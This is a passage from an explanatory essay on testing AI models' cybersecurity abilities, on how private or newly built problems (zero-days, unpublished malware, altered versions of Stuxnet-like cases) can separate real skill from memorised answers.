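The most direct remedy is to use problems with no published solution. A model that finds a zero-day can't be remembering a published answer, so the two new V8 flaws that GPT-6 Astra found are stronger evidence of its ability than its perfect score on ExploitBench. Irregular's tests on real products have the same advantage. But failures are hard to interpret, because if a model finds nothing in a phone's software, the phone may have no flaw that anyone could find, and there is no record of how long a person took to solve the same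 problem.

Testers can instead write new problems and keep them private, as was done with the reverse-engineering programs in SRE-Bench. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for this benchmark, in which GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0 per cent of the challenges on its first attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol 55.9 per cent. But Zhang's paper on the benchmark reported that GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved only 31.5 per cent of files. The two tests may have used different settings or counted success differently, and the exact scores deserve little weight until somebody explains the gap. Keeping the problems private is also hard, because testing a company's model usually means sending them to that company's computers.

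Security firms can also draw fresh test problems from malware they have not yet written about. When models called fast16 a rootkit, for instance, the right answer had not been published anywhere. A firm could run several models on each new state tool before publication and release the results with its report. This would delay the report by a few days, which is short compared with the time it usually takes to discover such malware. The firm would need to record any hints it gave the models. It would also need to include dull files as well as famous ones, or the test would favour cases already known to be interesting.

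For a test that resembles a famous case, a tester can keep the structure and change the facts. A version of Stuxnet's valve attack might involve an invented chemical plant with 11 stages instead of 15, different valves and a protection system that fails in another way. A model that relied on memory would tend to produce the numbers from Natanz. The tester could then give the model both versions and compare:

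effect of memory ≈ score on the published case − score on the new case

This works only if the new case is equally hard. OpenAI's two exploit tests are roughly such a pair, but a model could score lower on the newer flaws just because they are harder. The usual way to match difficulty is to have skilled people attempt both cases. But experts in industrial sabotage have all read about Stuxnet, as the model has, so they too would find the published case easier. It would be better to match the new case against other unpublished ones, and to use the famous case only to see how much a model remembers.
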